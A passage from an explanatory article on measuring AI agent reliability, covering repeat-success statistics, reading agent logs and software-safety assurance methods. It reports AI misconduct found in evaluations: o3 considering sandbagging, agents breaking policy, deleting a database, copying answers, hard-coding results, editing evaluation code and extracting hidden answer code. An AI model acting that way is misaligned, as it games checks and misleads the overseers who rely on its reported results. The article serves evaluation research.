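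Between Haiku and GPT-5.5, predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.82, robustness rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and consistency stayed at 0.72. Almost all of the gain in overall reliability therefore came from predictability, the part that follows accuracy most closely. But the consistency score doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is much more likely to repeat a correct result, because much of Haiku's consistency comes from failing at the same tasks every time. The small changes in robustness and consistency therefore support the researchers' claim less than they seem to.

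Reliability trends also differ between the benchmarks. From Haiku to GPT-5.5, accuracy rose by 50 percentage points on GAIA and 59 on *τ-bench*, but overall reliability rose by 0.10 on GAIA and 0.19 on *τ-bench*. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier in *τ-bench*, where the agent works in a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools. They also say that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scored 0.07 higher than GPT-5.2, but most of that difference comes from GPT-5.2's odd result on the fault test. Two benchmarks are too few to show which trend is more typical of the work people give to agents.

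Several choices in the study could change the size of the lag. The researchers used only one software setup for each benchmark, and the same model might be more or less consistent in another. They acknowledge that testing at temperature zero may overestimate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy. The weights are also a matter of judgment. The order and mix of actions together count for as much as the outcome, but an airline might care far more about consistent outcomes than about whether the agent looks up the fare before the customer's profile. However, the researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments, so they didn't pick them to fit the result.

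Higher consistency isn't always better. Someone who uses an agent to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and an agent that can try several approaches may recover better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and advise users to reweight the scores or leave out those that don't suit their purpose.

### Would perfect accuracy make reliability redundant?

Two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues argue in an appendix that accuracy guarantees reliability only when it is perfect, and that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

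Measuring outcome consistency adds less information as an agent's accuracy approaches 100%, because at accuracy a, true consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². An agent with 80% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy. At 99% it is 0.96, so measuring consistency adds little.

The researchers add that accuracy will probably stay well below 100% because benchmark designers keep writing harder tests. That is a good reason to keep measuring consistency on new benchmarks, but it matters less to an airline, whose customers' requests don't get harder when a new benchmark is published. An agent could become nearly perfect at changing flights while still failing half the tasks in the latest benchmark.

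Robustness and safety are stronger reasons to measure reliability separately. High accuracy under ordinary conditions doesn't limit how much an agent's accuracy can drop when customers word their requests differently. Including reworded requests in the test would make the average reflect those failures, but finding their cause would require a separate comparison. Accuracy also doesn't measure how severe failures are, however rare they become.

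In their blog post, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a separate concern. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They admit that extending the preprint's results in a straight line would put agents at 100% reliability in three years, but they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. The preprint doesn't test that expectation, because none of its agents scored above 90% overall.

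## The case for examining how the agent reached its result

Repeated runs show how often an agent succeeds, and altered conditions show what its success depends on, if the evaluator thinks to alter the right ones. But to learn why a particular run went well, the evaluator has to read the logs. An agent may have booked the cheapest flight because it compared the fares or because that flight happened to be first in the list, and the booking would be the same either way.

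### Three inferences behind a decision to use an agent

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a company that adopts an agent because of a benchmark score infers that the agent has the capability the test's designers wanted to measure, that this capability will be useful in the company's own work, and that the agent will be safe to use. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the grader counted every pass correctly, and the researchers argue that evaluators need logs to check all three. They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks, then compared what they found with failures that groups such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had reported.

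A benchmark score can overstate or understate an agent's capability. Some agents that had to answer questions by searching the web found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers. But in some evaluations, errors in using tools account for at least half of the failed tasks, and researchers at Transluce improved an agent's results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. The AI Security Institute found that it was underestimating models on another cybersecurity test because they sometimes refused to continue, which a grader records as the same failure as being unable to do the task.

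An agent with a real capability may still not be useful at work, because the conditions differ from those of the evaluation. Most evaluations stop an agent after a set time or number of tokens. One analysis of cybersecurity agents found that their performance kept rising with the logarithm of the tokens they used, up to 50 million. An evaluator who sees in the logs that many runs stopped at the limit knows that the score partly reflects the limit. The paper also cites METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-Bench solutions that pass the automated tests, often because the code was hard to read or ignored the project's standards. This example is less persuasive, because those faults are in the finished code and a stricter grader could find them without a log.

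Logs matter most for judging whether an agent is safe to use. Apollo Research found a case in which OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly. A model that had never considered it would have given the same answer, so grading the outcome could not have revealed the difference. In another study, web agents that had to follow a policy document broke the policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a few incidents may be enough to answer a safety question. One log of an agent deleting a database proves that it can happen, though finding out how often it happens still takes many runs.

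### How much a log adds to one success

Bayes' rule shows how process evidence could improve a prediction. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent handles a certain type of rebooking either by a sound method, which succeeds 98% of the time, or by a fragile one, which succeeds 30% of the time. The airline doesn't know which method the agent uses and considers them equally likely. The agent then completes one run, so

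P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.77.

If the agent uses the same method next time, its chance of success is 0.77 × 0.98 + 0.23 × 0.30, or about 82%.

Now the airline looks in the log for a sign of checking, such as the agent rereading the fare rules before changing the booking. Suppose this sign appears in 90% of sound runs and 40% of fragile ones, whether or not the run succeeds.

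| What the airline knows | Probability that the method is sound | Chance that the next run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One success, log unread | 77% | 82% |
| One success, checking in the log | 88% | 90% |
| One success, no checking in the log | 35% | 54% |
| Two successes, logs unread | 91% | 92% |
| One success and one failure, logs unread | 9% | 36% |

Finding no checking in the log changes the prediction much more than finding some, because sound runs rarely lack it. The log is worth reading, but on these numbers a second run is more informative, since it moves the prediction to either 92% or 36%. This comparison depends on how well checking distinguishes sound runs from fragile ones. If only 5% of fragile runs showed any checking, the log would move the prediction to 97% or 47% and would be about as informative as another run.

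The calculation also assumes that the agent uses the same method on every run. If it chose between the two at random each time, its chance of success on the next run would be 64% regardless of what the first log contained. Real agents are probably somewhere in between. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs often diverged early and followed different strategies, so one log predicts the next run less well than the table suggests.

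After enough runs, logs add little to an estimate of the success rate on a single task. If only two success rates were possible, ten successes in a row would make the odds in favour of the sound method about 138,000 to 1, and a log showing no checking would lower the prediction by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In practice more than two rates are possible, so ten runs are not enough. But with hundreds of runs, the number of successes alone gives the rate to within a few percentage points, as long as conditions stay the same.

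An agent's log can reveal that its method would fail if conditions changed, which hundreds of successes under the same conditions can't. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a test that asks an agent, for example, whether anyone wrote a postmortem (a review of what went wrong) after a particular incident. Suppose nobody did, and the agent answers "no" after searching only one of the places where a postmortem might be. It will be right every time the evaluator repeats the task, until somebody files a postmortem in a place it doesn't search.

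Flynt's software compares the agent's searches with a list of places the agent had to check. In one case, two language models acting as judges gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but Flynt's software gave it zero because the agent had never retrieved the document the answer depended on. Flynt thinks such cases are common, but a few case studies by the tool's developer can't establish that. An evaluator could also expose the careless agent without a log, by adding a task in which the postmortem exists, but with the log the evaluator can see which task to add.

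### A precedent in software safety

Engineers who assess software for reactors and aircraft have long had to combine evidence about how a system was made with a record of it working. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two schools. The "statistical" school runs the software under realistic conditions and estimates its failure rate. The "perfectionist" school uses reviews, systematic testing and mathematical proofs to build confidence that the software has no defects.

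Good development practice doesn't translate into a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, say there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions keeps failures below a particular threshold. They argue that such evidence can instead support a probability, P, that the software has no faults. Software without faults never fails, so

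chance of no failure in T uses = P + (1 − P) × chance that faulty software survives T uses.

The chance that a system never fails is at least the probability that it has no faults, however long it runs. This matters for systems that stay in use for a long time. Bertolino and Strigini consider an airliner model with 400 aircraft, each making 300 flights a year for 30 years. If its software fails once in a million flights on average, the chance of no failure over that period is under 3%. If there is a 90% probability that the software has no faults, the chance of no failure is at least 90%.

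Testing then adds to this. Suppose the software has handled n demands without failing, and any faulty version would fail on each demand with probability q. The chance that it survives the next m demands is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^n].

Nobody knows q, so Strigini and Povyakalo use the value that gives the worst result. If q were close to 1, the software would almost certainly have failed already, and if it were close to 0, a fault would hardly matter. The worst value is in between, where a faulty system could easily have passed the tests and still fail later. Engineers call this *conservative Bayesian inference*. If P is 50% and the next period is as long as the failure-free record, the worst-case chance of getting through it is 83%. If P is 90%, the chance is 97%. If P is zero, the worst case is also zero, because the calculation then includes no assumption about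 how often the software fails.

An assessor can also start from the weaker belief that the failure rate is probably low, rather than that the system never fails. Most of the risk then comes from the possibility that the rate is high. Strigini (2025) imagines an airliner industry in which 90% of newly certified models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, but the other 10% have one on every hundredth flight. A passenger on a new model would face a risk of about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the bad models. Safe flights would then lower the estimate, since a bad model would soon have an accident.

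*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) calculates how fast this happens. The table below assumes that an expert has judged from other evidence that the software probably fails on no more than 0.05% of demands. It shows the highest failure probability consistent with that belief, given how confident the expert was and how many demands the software has since handled without failing.

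| Demands without failure | Expert 90% confident | Expert 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.05% |
| 10 | 0.42% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.089% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.054% | 0.050% |

Before any testing, the more confident expert can claim a failure probability about ten times lower than the other expert can. After 1,000 demands the two claims are almost the same, much as the log stopped making much difference after many runs in the rebooking example. Neither claim can fall below 0.05%, because neither expert expressed any belief about lower rates.

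The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s shows why assessors wanted such a method. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported a failure rate of one in 10,000 for the reactor's main protection software. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware system. The regulators accepted that figure on qualitative evidence, including the quality of the production process and an analysis of the code. Extensive realistic testing supported it only later. Bishop and colleagues note that nobody had stated how confident the assessors were, or needed to be.

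### Where the comparison with an agent's log breaks down

Researchers are still extending these methods. Salako's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives new worst-case predictions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses Bayesian methods to estimate the chance that a language model will complete its next n tasks without failing. The mathematics can be applied to agents fairly easily, but the evidence it relies on is harder to transfer.

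A record of how engineers developed a program is evidence about every run. Bishop and colleagues explain that conventional software that fails in certain circumstances will fail again whenever those circumstances recur exactly. An agent's log is evidence about only one run, because the agent may act differently next time. Evidence about how the agent was built is more like a program's development record. For example, if ordinary code blocks every refund above a limit, an engineer can inspect that code and confirm that the limit holds whatever the model does.

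A claim that an agent is perfect would also be hard to defend. Bertolino and Strigini consider such claims plausible only for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for narrow types of failure that engineers can rule out by proof. A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right for critical products, which their owners would normally withdraw and repair after a failure. But an agent that fails one run in five is already known to be imperfect, and its owner may still find it useful.

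*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1996) describes the nearest equivalent to reading a log, a grader that checks a program's memory as well as its output. The grader can reject a test with a correct output if the program entered a wrong internal state on the way, since the same fault might cause a failure on another input. This requires knowing what the internal state should have been, which nobody can specify fully for an agent that may solve a task in several good ways. The text of the agent's reasoning may also not reflect how the model reached its answer, so Flynt checks only observable actions such as searches.

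Bertolino and Strigini warn that complex programs can be very reliable despite many bugs, because bad internal data often never affects the output. An agent may likewise retry a tool blindly, recover every time and be quite dependable. A messy log is a reason for suspicion, but someone still has to measure how often messy runs lead to later failures.

Software engineers have rarely had the data for the equivalent measurement, which requires knowing how often a given development process produces fault-free software. Bertolino and Strigini complained in 1998 that nobody was collecting suitable statistics. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) was still proposing an experiment to validate the step from confidence that software is fault-free to predictions about failure. Evaluators of agents have an easier task because they can run an agent hundreds of times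 and test whether signs in its logs predict later results.

Updates can weaken both kinds of evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use safe driving before a software change to support claims about safety afterwards, assuming the change was an improvement. An airline can't simply assume that when its model provider ships an update, and the old logs may describe methods the agent no longer uses.

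### Objections to reading logs

One of the three objections Kirgis and colleagues answer is that most of their examples come from badly made tests, so evaluators should write better tests. They agree in principle but reply that nobody can foresee every shortcut a capable agent might find. This is a good reason to read logs whenever a test or an agent is new, but a weaker one once the evaluator has found and closed the shortcuts, though an improved agent may find others.

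Another objection is that "a win is a win" and that separate tests can deal with safety and robustness. Kirgis and colleagues reply that evaluators need to study patterns across many logs to judge whether the agent would still succeed after a change. But these patterns only suggest an answer. They themselves warn against inferring causes from logs without an experiment, so the evaluator still has to make the change and run the agent again.

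The last objection is that people can't read every long log, so evaluators hand the work to language models, which make mistakes and need checking too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. Their figures only partly support this. In their *τ-bench* case study, they asked models to use logs to identify faulty test tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that the researchers judged faulty, but it also flagged 12 that they judged sound. A model with that record can draw up a shortlist for people to check, but its raw counts would be misleading.

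They argue that an agent has to process its growing record at every step, while a judge reads the whole log only a few times, so reading a log plausibly takes less computation than making another run. They also claim that close reading is more informative than additional runs, but they report no measurement to support this, so it remains a judgement. In the rebooking example, the second run was more informative than the log, though stronger evidence in the log would have made the two about equally informative. An evaluator could test the claim by using the same amount of computation for each and comparing how well they predict the agent's later successes.

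## How often a success repeats on the same task

The airline has seen its agent complete one rebooking. The chance that the agent would complete the same request again depends on its average success rate and on how much its success probability varies from task to task.

### From one success to the next

The chance of a second success after a first is pass^2 divided by pass@1, the ratio behind the earlier formula based on outcome consistency. If p is the agent's success probability on a task drawn at random from the task population, this ratio is

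mean of p² / mean of p.

In a toy example from Milletarì and Kundu, an agent completes one task 20% of the time and an easier task 80% of the time, and the easier task makes up 25% of requests. The chance that a single run succeeds (pass@1) is 0.35, and the chance that two runs on the same task both succeed (pass^2) is 0.19. After one success, the forecast for another run on the same task rises from 35% to 0.19/0.35, or 54%. The forecast rises, even though the agent hasn't improved, because the task is now more likely to be the easier one, which produces 57% of successes.

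The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures how strong this effect is. It is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total variance is m(1 − m), where m is pass@1, and the part that comes from differences between tasks is the variance of p. So

ICC = variance of p / (m(1 − m)).

The mean of p² equals m² plus the variance of p. Dividing by m gives

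chance of a second success after a first = m + ICC(1 − m).

One success raises the forecast from m toward 100% by a fraction of the distance equal to the ICC. One failure lowers it toward zero by the same fraction, to m(1 − ICC). The toy population has an ICC of 0.30, so the forecast is 54% after a success and 25% after a failure. If the agent had the same success probability on every task, the ICC would be 0 and one result would not change the airline's forecast. If it always completed some tasks and never completed the others, the ICC would be 1 and one success would guarantee success on the next run of the same task.

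The formula works for any spread of success probabilities, as long as the evaluator draws the task at random and repeated runs on a given task are independent of each other.

### Laplace's rule of succession

An airline with no record of the agent knows neither m nor the ICC. A traditional answer in such cases is the rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After s successes in n runs, the chance that the next run succeeds is

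(s + 1)/(n + 2).

After one success in one run, Laplace's rule gives a 2/3 chance that the next run succeeds. The rule assumes that every success probability p between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. The mean of p is then 1/2 and the mean of p² is 1/3, and dividing the second by the first gives 2/3. In the other formula, this corresponds to an m of 0.5 and an ICC of 1/3.

Those values may not suit a particular agent. In the toy population, Laplace's rule gives 67% after one success, when the correct figure is 54%. The gap is wider after 20 successes in a row, when the rule gives 95% but the correct forecast can't exceed 80%, the agent's highest success rate on any task. The agent's record on similar tasks is a better starting point than assuming that all success rates are equally likely.

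### Estimating pass^k from repeated runs

To use the formula, an evaluator needs pass^2, and longer series need pass^k for larger k. The unbiased estimate described earlier, the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, comes from Yao and colleagues' *τ-bench*. For a task with c successes in n runs, it is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is zero if c is less than k. With 16 successes in 20 runs and k = 4, there are 4,845 ways to choose four runs, and 1,820 of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.38, compared with 0.41 from raising the observed success rate to the fourth power.

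The estimate for a single task is imprecise even after 20 runs. Its standard error in this example is about 0.19, by the exact variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive, so evaluators average the estimates over many tasks. Dividing the average for pass^2 by pass@1 gives the chance that a success repeats.

### Twenty runs on each of 507 business tasks

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) collected enough repeated runs to apply these formulas to work much like the airline's. Their benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks at five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel company, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consultancy's IT and HR desk. They based the workflows on a confidential collection of real support cases but don't claim that the tasks are representative of office work.

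In each run, the agent receives the company's policy, tools for reading and changing its records, and a request from a customer or employee, played by the language model GPT-5.4-mini. The opening request is the same every time, but the simulated user gives further details only if the agent asks. At the end, a program compares the company's records with the one correct final state. The run fails if a value is wrong, a record is missing or there is an extra change. In 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last message.

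Eighteen models each attempted every task 20 times, with the records restored before each run, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The table below shows six of the models.

| | pass@1 | Published pass^20 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks passed in no run | Share of successes from tasks passed all 20 times | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 | 71% | 94% |
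| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 | 39% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 | 78% | 94% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 | 23% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | 38 | 54 | 14% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 15.53% | 70 | 222 | 43% | 82% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published results. Opus 5 passed 241 tasks all 20 times, and those tasks account for 4,820 of its roughly 6,743 successes, or 71%. This share also estimates the chance that a first success would be followed by 19 more, since it equals the proportion of tasks passed all 20 times divided by pass@1.

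The chance that a success repeats on another run of the same task can be calculated from the standard error of pass@1, which depends on how much success rates vary between tasks. For Opus 5, the standard error is 1.91 percentage points over 507 tasks, which implies a variance of 0.185 between the observed success rates. Subtracting the variance due to luck over 20 runs per task leaves 0.183. The total variance is 0.665 × 0.335, or 0.223, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that is between tasks, is 0.183 / 0.223, or 0.82. The chance of a repeat is therefore 0.665 + 0.82 × 0.335, or 94%.

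### Why the average can't be raised to the 20th power

Raising Opus 5's pass@1 of 66.5% to the 20th power gives about 0.03%, but the observed pass^20 is 47.5%. The same error gave 12% instead of 19% in the toy population, and is much larger here because the agent's failures are concentrated on certain tasks. The agent passed nearly half the tasks every time, so pass^20 can't be lower than those tasks' share of the total, however often it failed the others.

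Most of Opus 5's successes are repeatable. The fall from 66.5% to 47.5% is a real loss, because 29% of the agent's successes were on tasks that it also failed at least once. But the fall is small for 20 consecutive runs. Li and colleagues call it a steep drop in reliability, a description that fits Qwen3.8-27B much better. That model completed 453 of the 507 tasks at least once, but only 38 every time.

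The agent would probably sometimes fail some of the 241 tasks, because an agent with a 95% chance of success on a task would still pass all 20 runs 36% of the time.

### Two agents with nearly the same average

GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 have almost the same pass@1, within the margin of error, but Opus 5 passed 241 tasks on every run and GPT-5.4 only 128. After one success, the chance of another on the same task is 94% for Opus 5 and 85% for GPT-5.4. After one failure, the chance that the next run succeeds is 12% for Opus 5 and 28% for GPT-5.4.

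Which agent is better depends on what the airline can do about failures. With Opus 5, the airline can learn from a few runs which kinds of request to send to human staff. GPT-5.4 is less predictable but completed more tasks at least once, 462 compared with 401 for Opus 5, so it would suit work that can be checked and safely retried.

A model with a lower average success rate can have more repeatable successes. Claude Opus 4.6 has a pass@1 of 32%, but its successes are more likely to repeat than those of Kimi-K3, which has a pass@1 of 57%. Opus 4.6 completed 69% of runs for the retailer but 8% for the car insurer. The retailer's tasks make up 19% of the benchmark but produced about 41% of Opus 4.6's successes.

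All six agents also repeat their successes more often than Laplace's rule predicts. The rule assumes that success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they were, about 24 of the 507 tasks would have no successes in 20 runs, and another 24 would have 20. Opus 5 failed every run on 106 tasks and succeeded in every run on 241. When Li and colleagues sorted tasks by difficulty for training, they instead used the Jeffreys prior, which assumes that probabilities near 0 and 1 are more common than those in the middle. After one success, it gives a 75% chance that the next run succeeds, which is close to the figures for Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B but far below the 94% for Opus 5.

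### How far to trust the 20-run figures

The published pass^20 figures don't all use the same method. Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task passed 19 times out of 20 still counts as 0.36 of a pass. They acknowledge that this overstates pass^20, but chose it because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart.

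With 20 runs, the unbiased estimate is the share of tasks passed in all of them. This is 25.2% for GPT-5.4, 13.4% for Kimi-K3 and 7.5% for Qwen3.8-27B, all well below the published figures. The published 47.53% for Opus 5 equals 241/507, so its row already appears to use the unbiased method. The published table therefore understates Opus 5's lead over the other three models.

Long series are also very sensitive to faults unrelated to the agent. A fault that spoils 3% of runs would break 46% of otherwise perfect 20-run series, but it would lower the chance of a single repeat by only about three percentage points. Thinkingbox has at least two possible sources of such faults. It counts a run as a failure if the connection to the model fails, and the simulated user sometimes invents facts.

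Two language models audited 1,000 conversations per agent and flagged about 53 of the simulated user's replies to GPT-5.4 and 9 of its replies to Opus 5 as unsupported or contradictory. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged replies they checked, and an invented fact does not necessarily make a run fail. Still, the simulated user could explain some of the gap between 241 and 128 tasks, though it is less likely to explain the gap between 94% and 85%.

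The strict check on the final records matters too, because failed runs often look successful. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 67% of them, the agent had changed at least one record, the last tool call had returned no error, and the conversation had ended normally. Anyone who counted these runs as successes would greatly overestimate how often agents repeat a success. However, the check doesn't cover the final message in 477 tasks, so an agent can pass those after telling the customer something false.

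### Training can make successes more repeatable

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for passing a separate set of tasks in the same environment. Its average success rate on a single run of a benchmark task (pass@1) rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu found no statistically significant difference between the model before and after training in the chance of at least one success in five runs or in 20.

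The trained agent therefore improved mostly by succeeding more often on tasks it could already complete sometimes. By the same calculation as in the table, the chance that one of its successes repeats rose from 74% to about 83%. A developer who checked only whether the agent could ever complete a task would have missed most of the improvement.

### Banking tasks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a benchmark of banking work, covers newer models but far fewer tasks. It tested four agents on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight runs per task. In half of the tasks, the agent receives a single assignment. In the other half, a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. For a *full pass*, the agent must meet every scored requirement. A program checks some requirements, and a language model judges others.

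Because Rupawalla reports pass^2, dividing it by the full-pass rate gives the chance of a repeat directly.

| | Full passes, single-turn | Chance that a full pass repeats | Full passes, multi-turn | Chance that a full pass repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.0% | 80% | 42.5% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.0% | 78% | 44.0% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 63% | 36.5% | 56% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.0% | 48% | 36.5% | 44% |

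On the multi-turn tasks, Grok and Gemini each made 73 full passes in 200 runs, but Gemini's were more likely to repeat on the same task. Grok fully passed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once, but none in all eight runs. A single success raises Grok's forecast chance of passing the next run on the same task only from 37% to 44%, so a successful demonstration would be weak evidence about the next run. GPT-6.1 Sol fully passed only 14 of the tasks at least once, but it passed five of them in all eight runs, and a single success raises its forecast chance from 43% to 85%.

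These percentages are rough because there were only 25 tasks of each type. The 95% interval for Grok's multi-turn pass rate is 27.5% to 45.5%, and the evidence was too weak to rank the agents on multi-turn completion. A second language model's pass/fail judgments matched the first's on 98.6% of multi-turn results, so inconsistent judging is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

Individual tasks show both kinds of variation. In one, the agent must credit a customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. Opus charged the fees twice in five of its eight runs and earned full marks in two, so a success on this task was a poor guide to its usual behaviour. In another, the agent must divide $40,000 among business partners. Opus and Sol got the division right in all eight runs, while Gemini got it wrong in all eight and Grok in seven. All 15 failures produced the same incorrect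 payments. An agent that always makes the same error will look unreliable on average, but repeated runs will quickly show where it goes wrong.

### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

In Thinkingbox and the multi-turn banking tasks, some variation between runs comes from the simulated person. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes that source. Its agents handle emergencies, such as an engine failure, in a simulated Cessna 172S or Piper PA-44-180. The simulator always responds to the same sequence of actions in the same way, so differences between runs come from the agent. Each of 12 models attempted 73 tasks three times. A run succeeds only if the agent meets every goal and never breaks a safety rule. Breaking a rule fails the run even if the agent later corrects the mistake.

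| | Success rate | pass^3 | Chance that a success is followed by two more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 86% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.7% | 20.5% | 45% |

The last column is pass^3 divided by the success rate. Qwen3.7-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded about equally often. Qwen's successes were more repeatable, but it broke a safety rule in about 10% of runs, compared with 0.5% for Gemini.

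Yuan and colleagues found that agents often skipped a step in one run that they completed in another run of the same task. Across all models, two thirds of failed runs achieved the most important goals, such as restarting the engine, but missed at least one other required goal. In many failures, therefore, the agent could handle the main part of the emergency but didn't reliably finish the procedure.

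### Why ICC alone can mislead

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed reporting ICC alongside accuracy. They ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, the test of research and tool use in Rabanser and colleagues' study, and on FRAMES, which requires combining information from several documents. The models are now old, but the number of runs makes the estimates for each question unusually precise. Both models in the table below could search the web, and the last column shows the result of the repeat formula.

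| | Model | pass@1 | ICC | Chance that a success repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 66% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 91% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 35% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 79% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 90% |
| | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 89% |

After one correct answer to one of the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o was five times as likely to answer that question correctly again, but its next answer was still more likely to be wrong than right. GPT-5 was much more likely both to answer these questions correctly and to repeat a correct answer. On FRAMES, GPT-5 also answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o, but it was no more likely to repeat a correct answer. The FRAMES comparison uses only 50 of the 824 questions, so the difference between repeat rates of 90% and 89% means little.

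ICC estimates from a few runs tend to be too high, because luck makes tasks look more different than they are. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 from two runs and 0.30 from 64 runs. Using the first figure would put the chance that a success repeats at 47% instead of 35%.

Mustahsan and colleagues classify an ICC below 0.5 as poor reliability and argue that an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if ICC improves too. This rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose one agent completes the same half of the tasks on every run and never completes the rest, so its ICC is 1. A second agent has a 99% chance of completing each task. Its ICC is 0 because its success probability doesn't differ between tasks. Replacing the first agent with the second would raise accuracy from 50% to 99%, but under the rule this improvement wouldn't be trustworthy because ICC would fall.

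The researchers acknowledge that a low ICC can mean the tasks hardly differ in difficulty. ICC also depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. Adding some tasks that every agent passes and some that every agent fails will raise it, even though the agents haven't changed. An airline comparing agents should therefore compare them on both pass@1 and the chance that a success repeats, measured on the same tasks. In the example, the second agent's successes have a 99% chance of repeating, even though its ICC is 0.

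## Whether a recorded success was a real one

An agent's successes on a benchmark may repeat 94% of the time, but the airline can expect something similar on its own bookings only if those successes were real. Repeated runs don't test whether they were, because false successes may repeat as dependably as real ones. A grader that accepts a wrong result will usually accept it again, and an agent that finds the answer sheet once can find it again.

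Suppose an agent really succeeds in a share s of its runs, and the grader passes a share f of the failures and fails a share e of the successes. Then

recorded success rate = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)f

and the share of recorded successes that are real is

s(1 − e) / [s(1 − e) + (1 − s)f].

Suppose the true success rate (s) is 60%, 15% of failures are recorded as successes (f), and 10% of successes are recorded as failures (e). The recorded success rate is also 60%, because the errors cancel out. But one in ten recorded successes is false, and you can't tell that from the average.

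A recorded success can be false because the agent took a shortcut that real work wouldn't offer, or because the grader checked too little. False failures often come from faults in the tasks.

### Shortcuts

Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. In the cases Kirgis and colleagues collected, agents in cybersecurity tests found published write-ups containing the exact answers. Coding agents on SWE-Bench read a later version of the code in the version history. Others returned hard-coded answers, or changed the evaluation code to report a success. These methods take some skill, but an agent fixing a new bug for a company has no later version of the code to read.

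When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depends almost entirely on how METR counts the runs in which Sol cheated.

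| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

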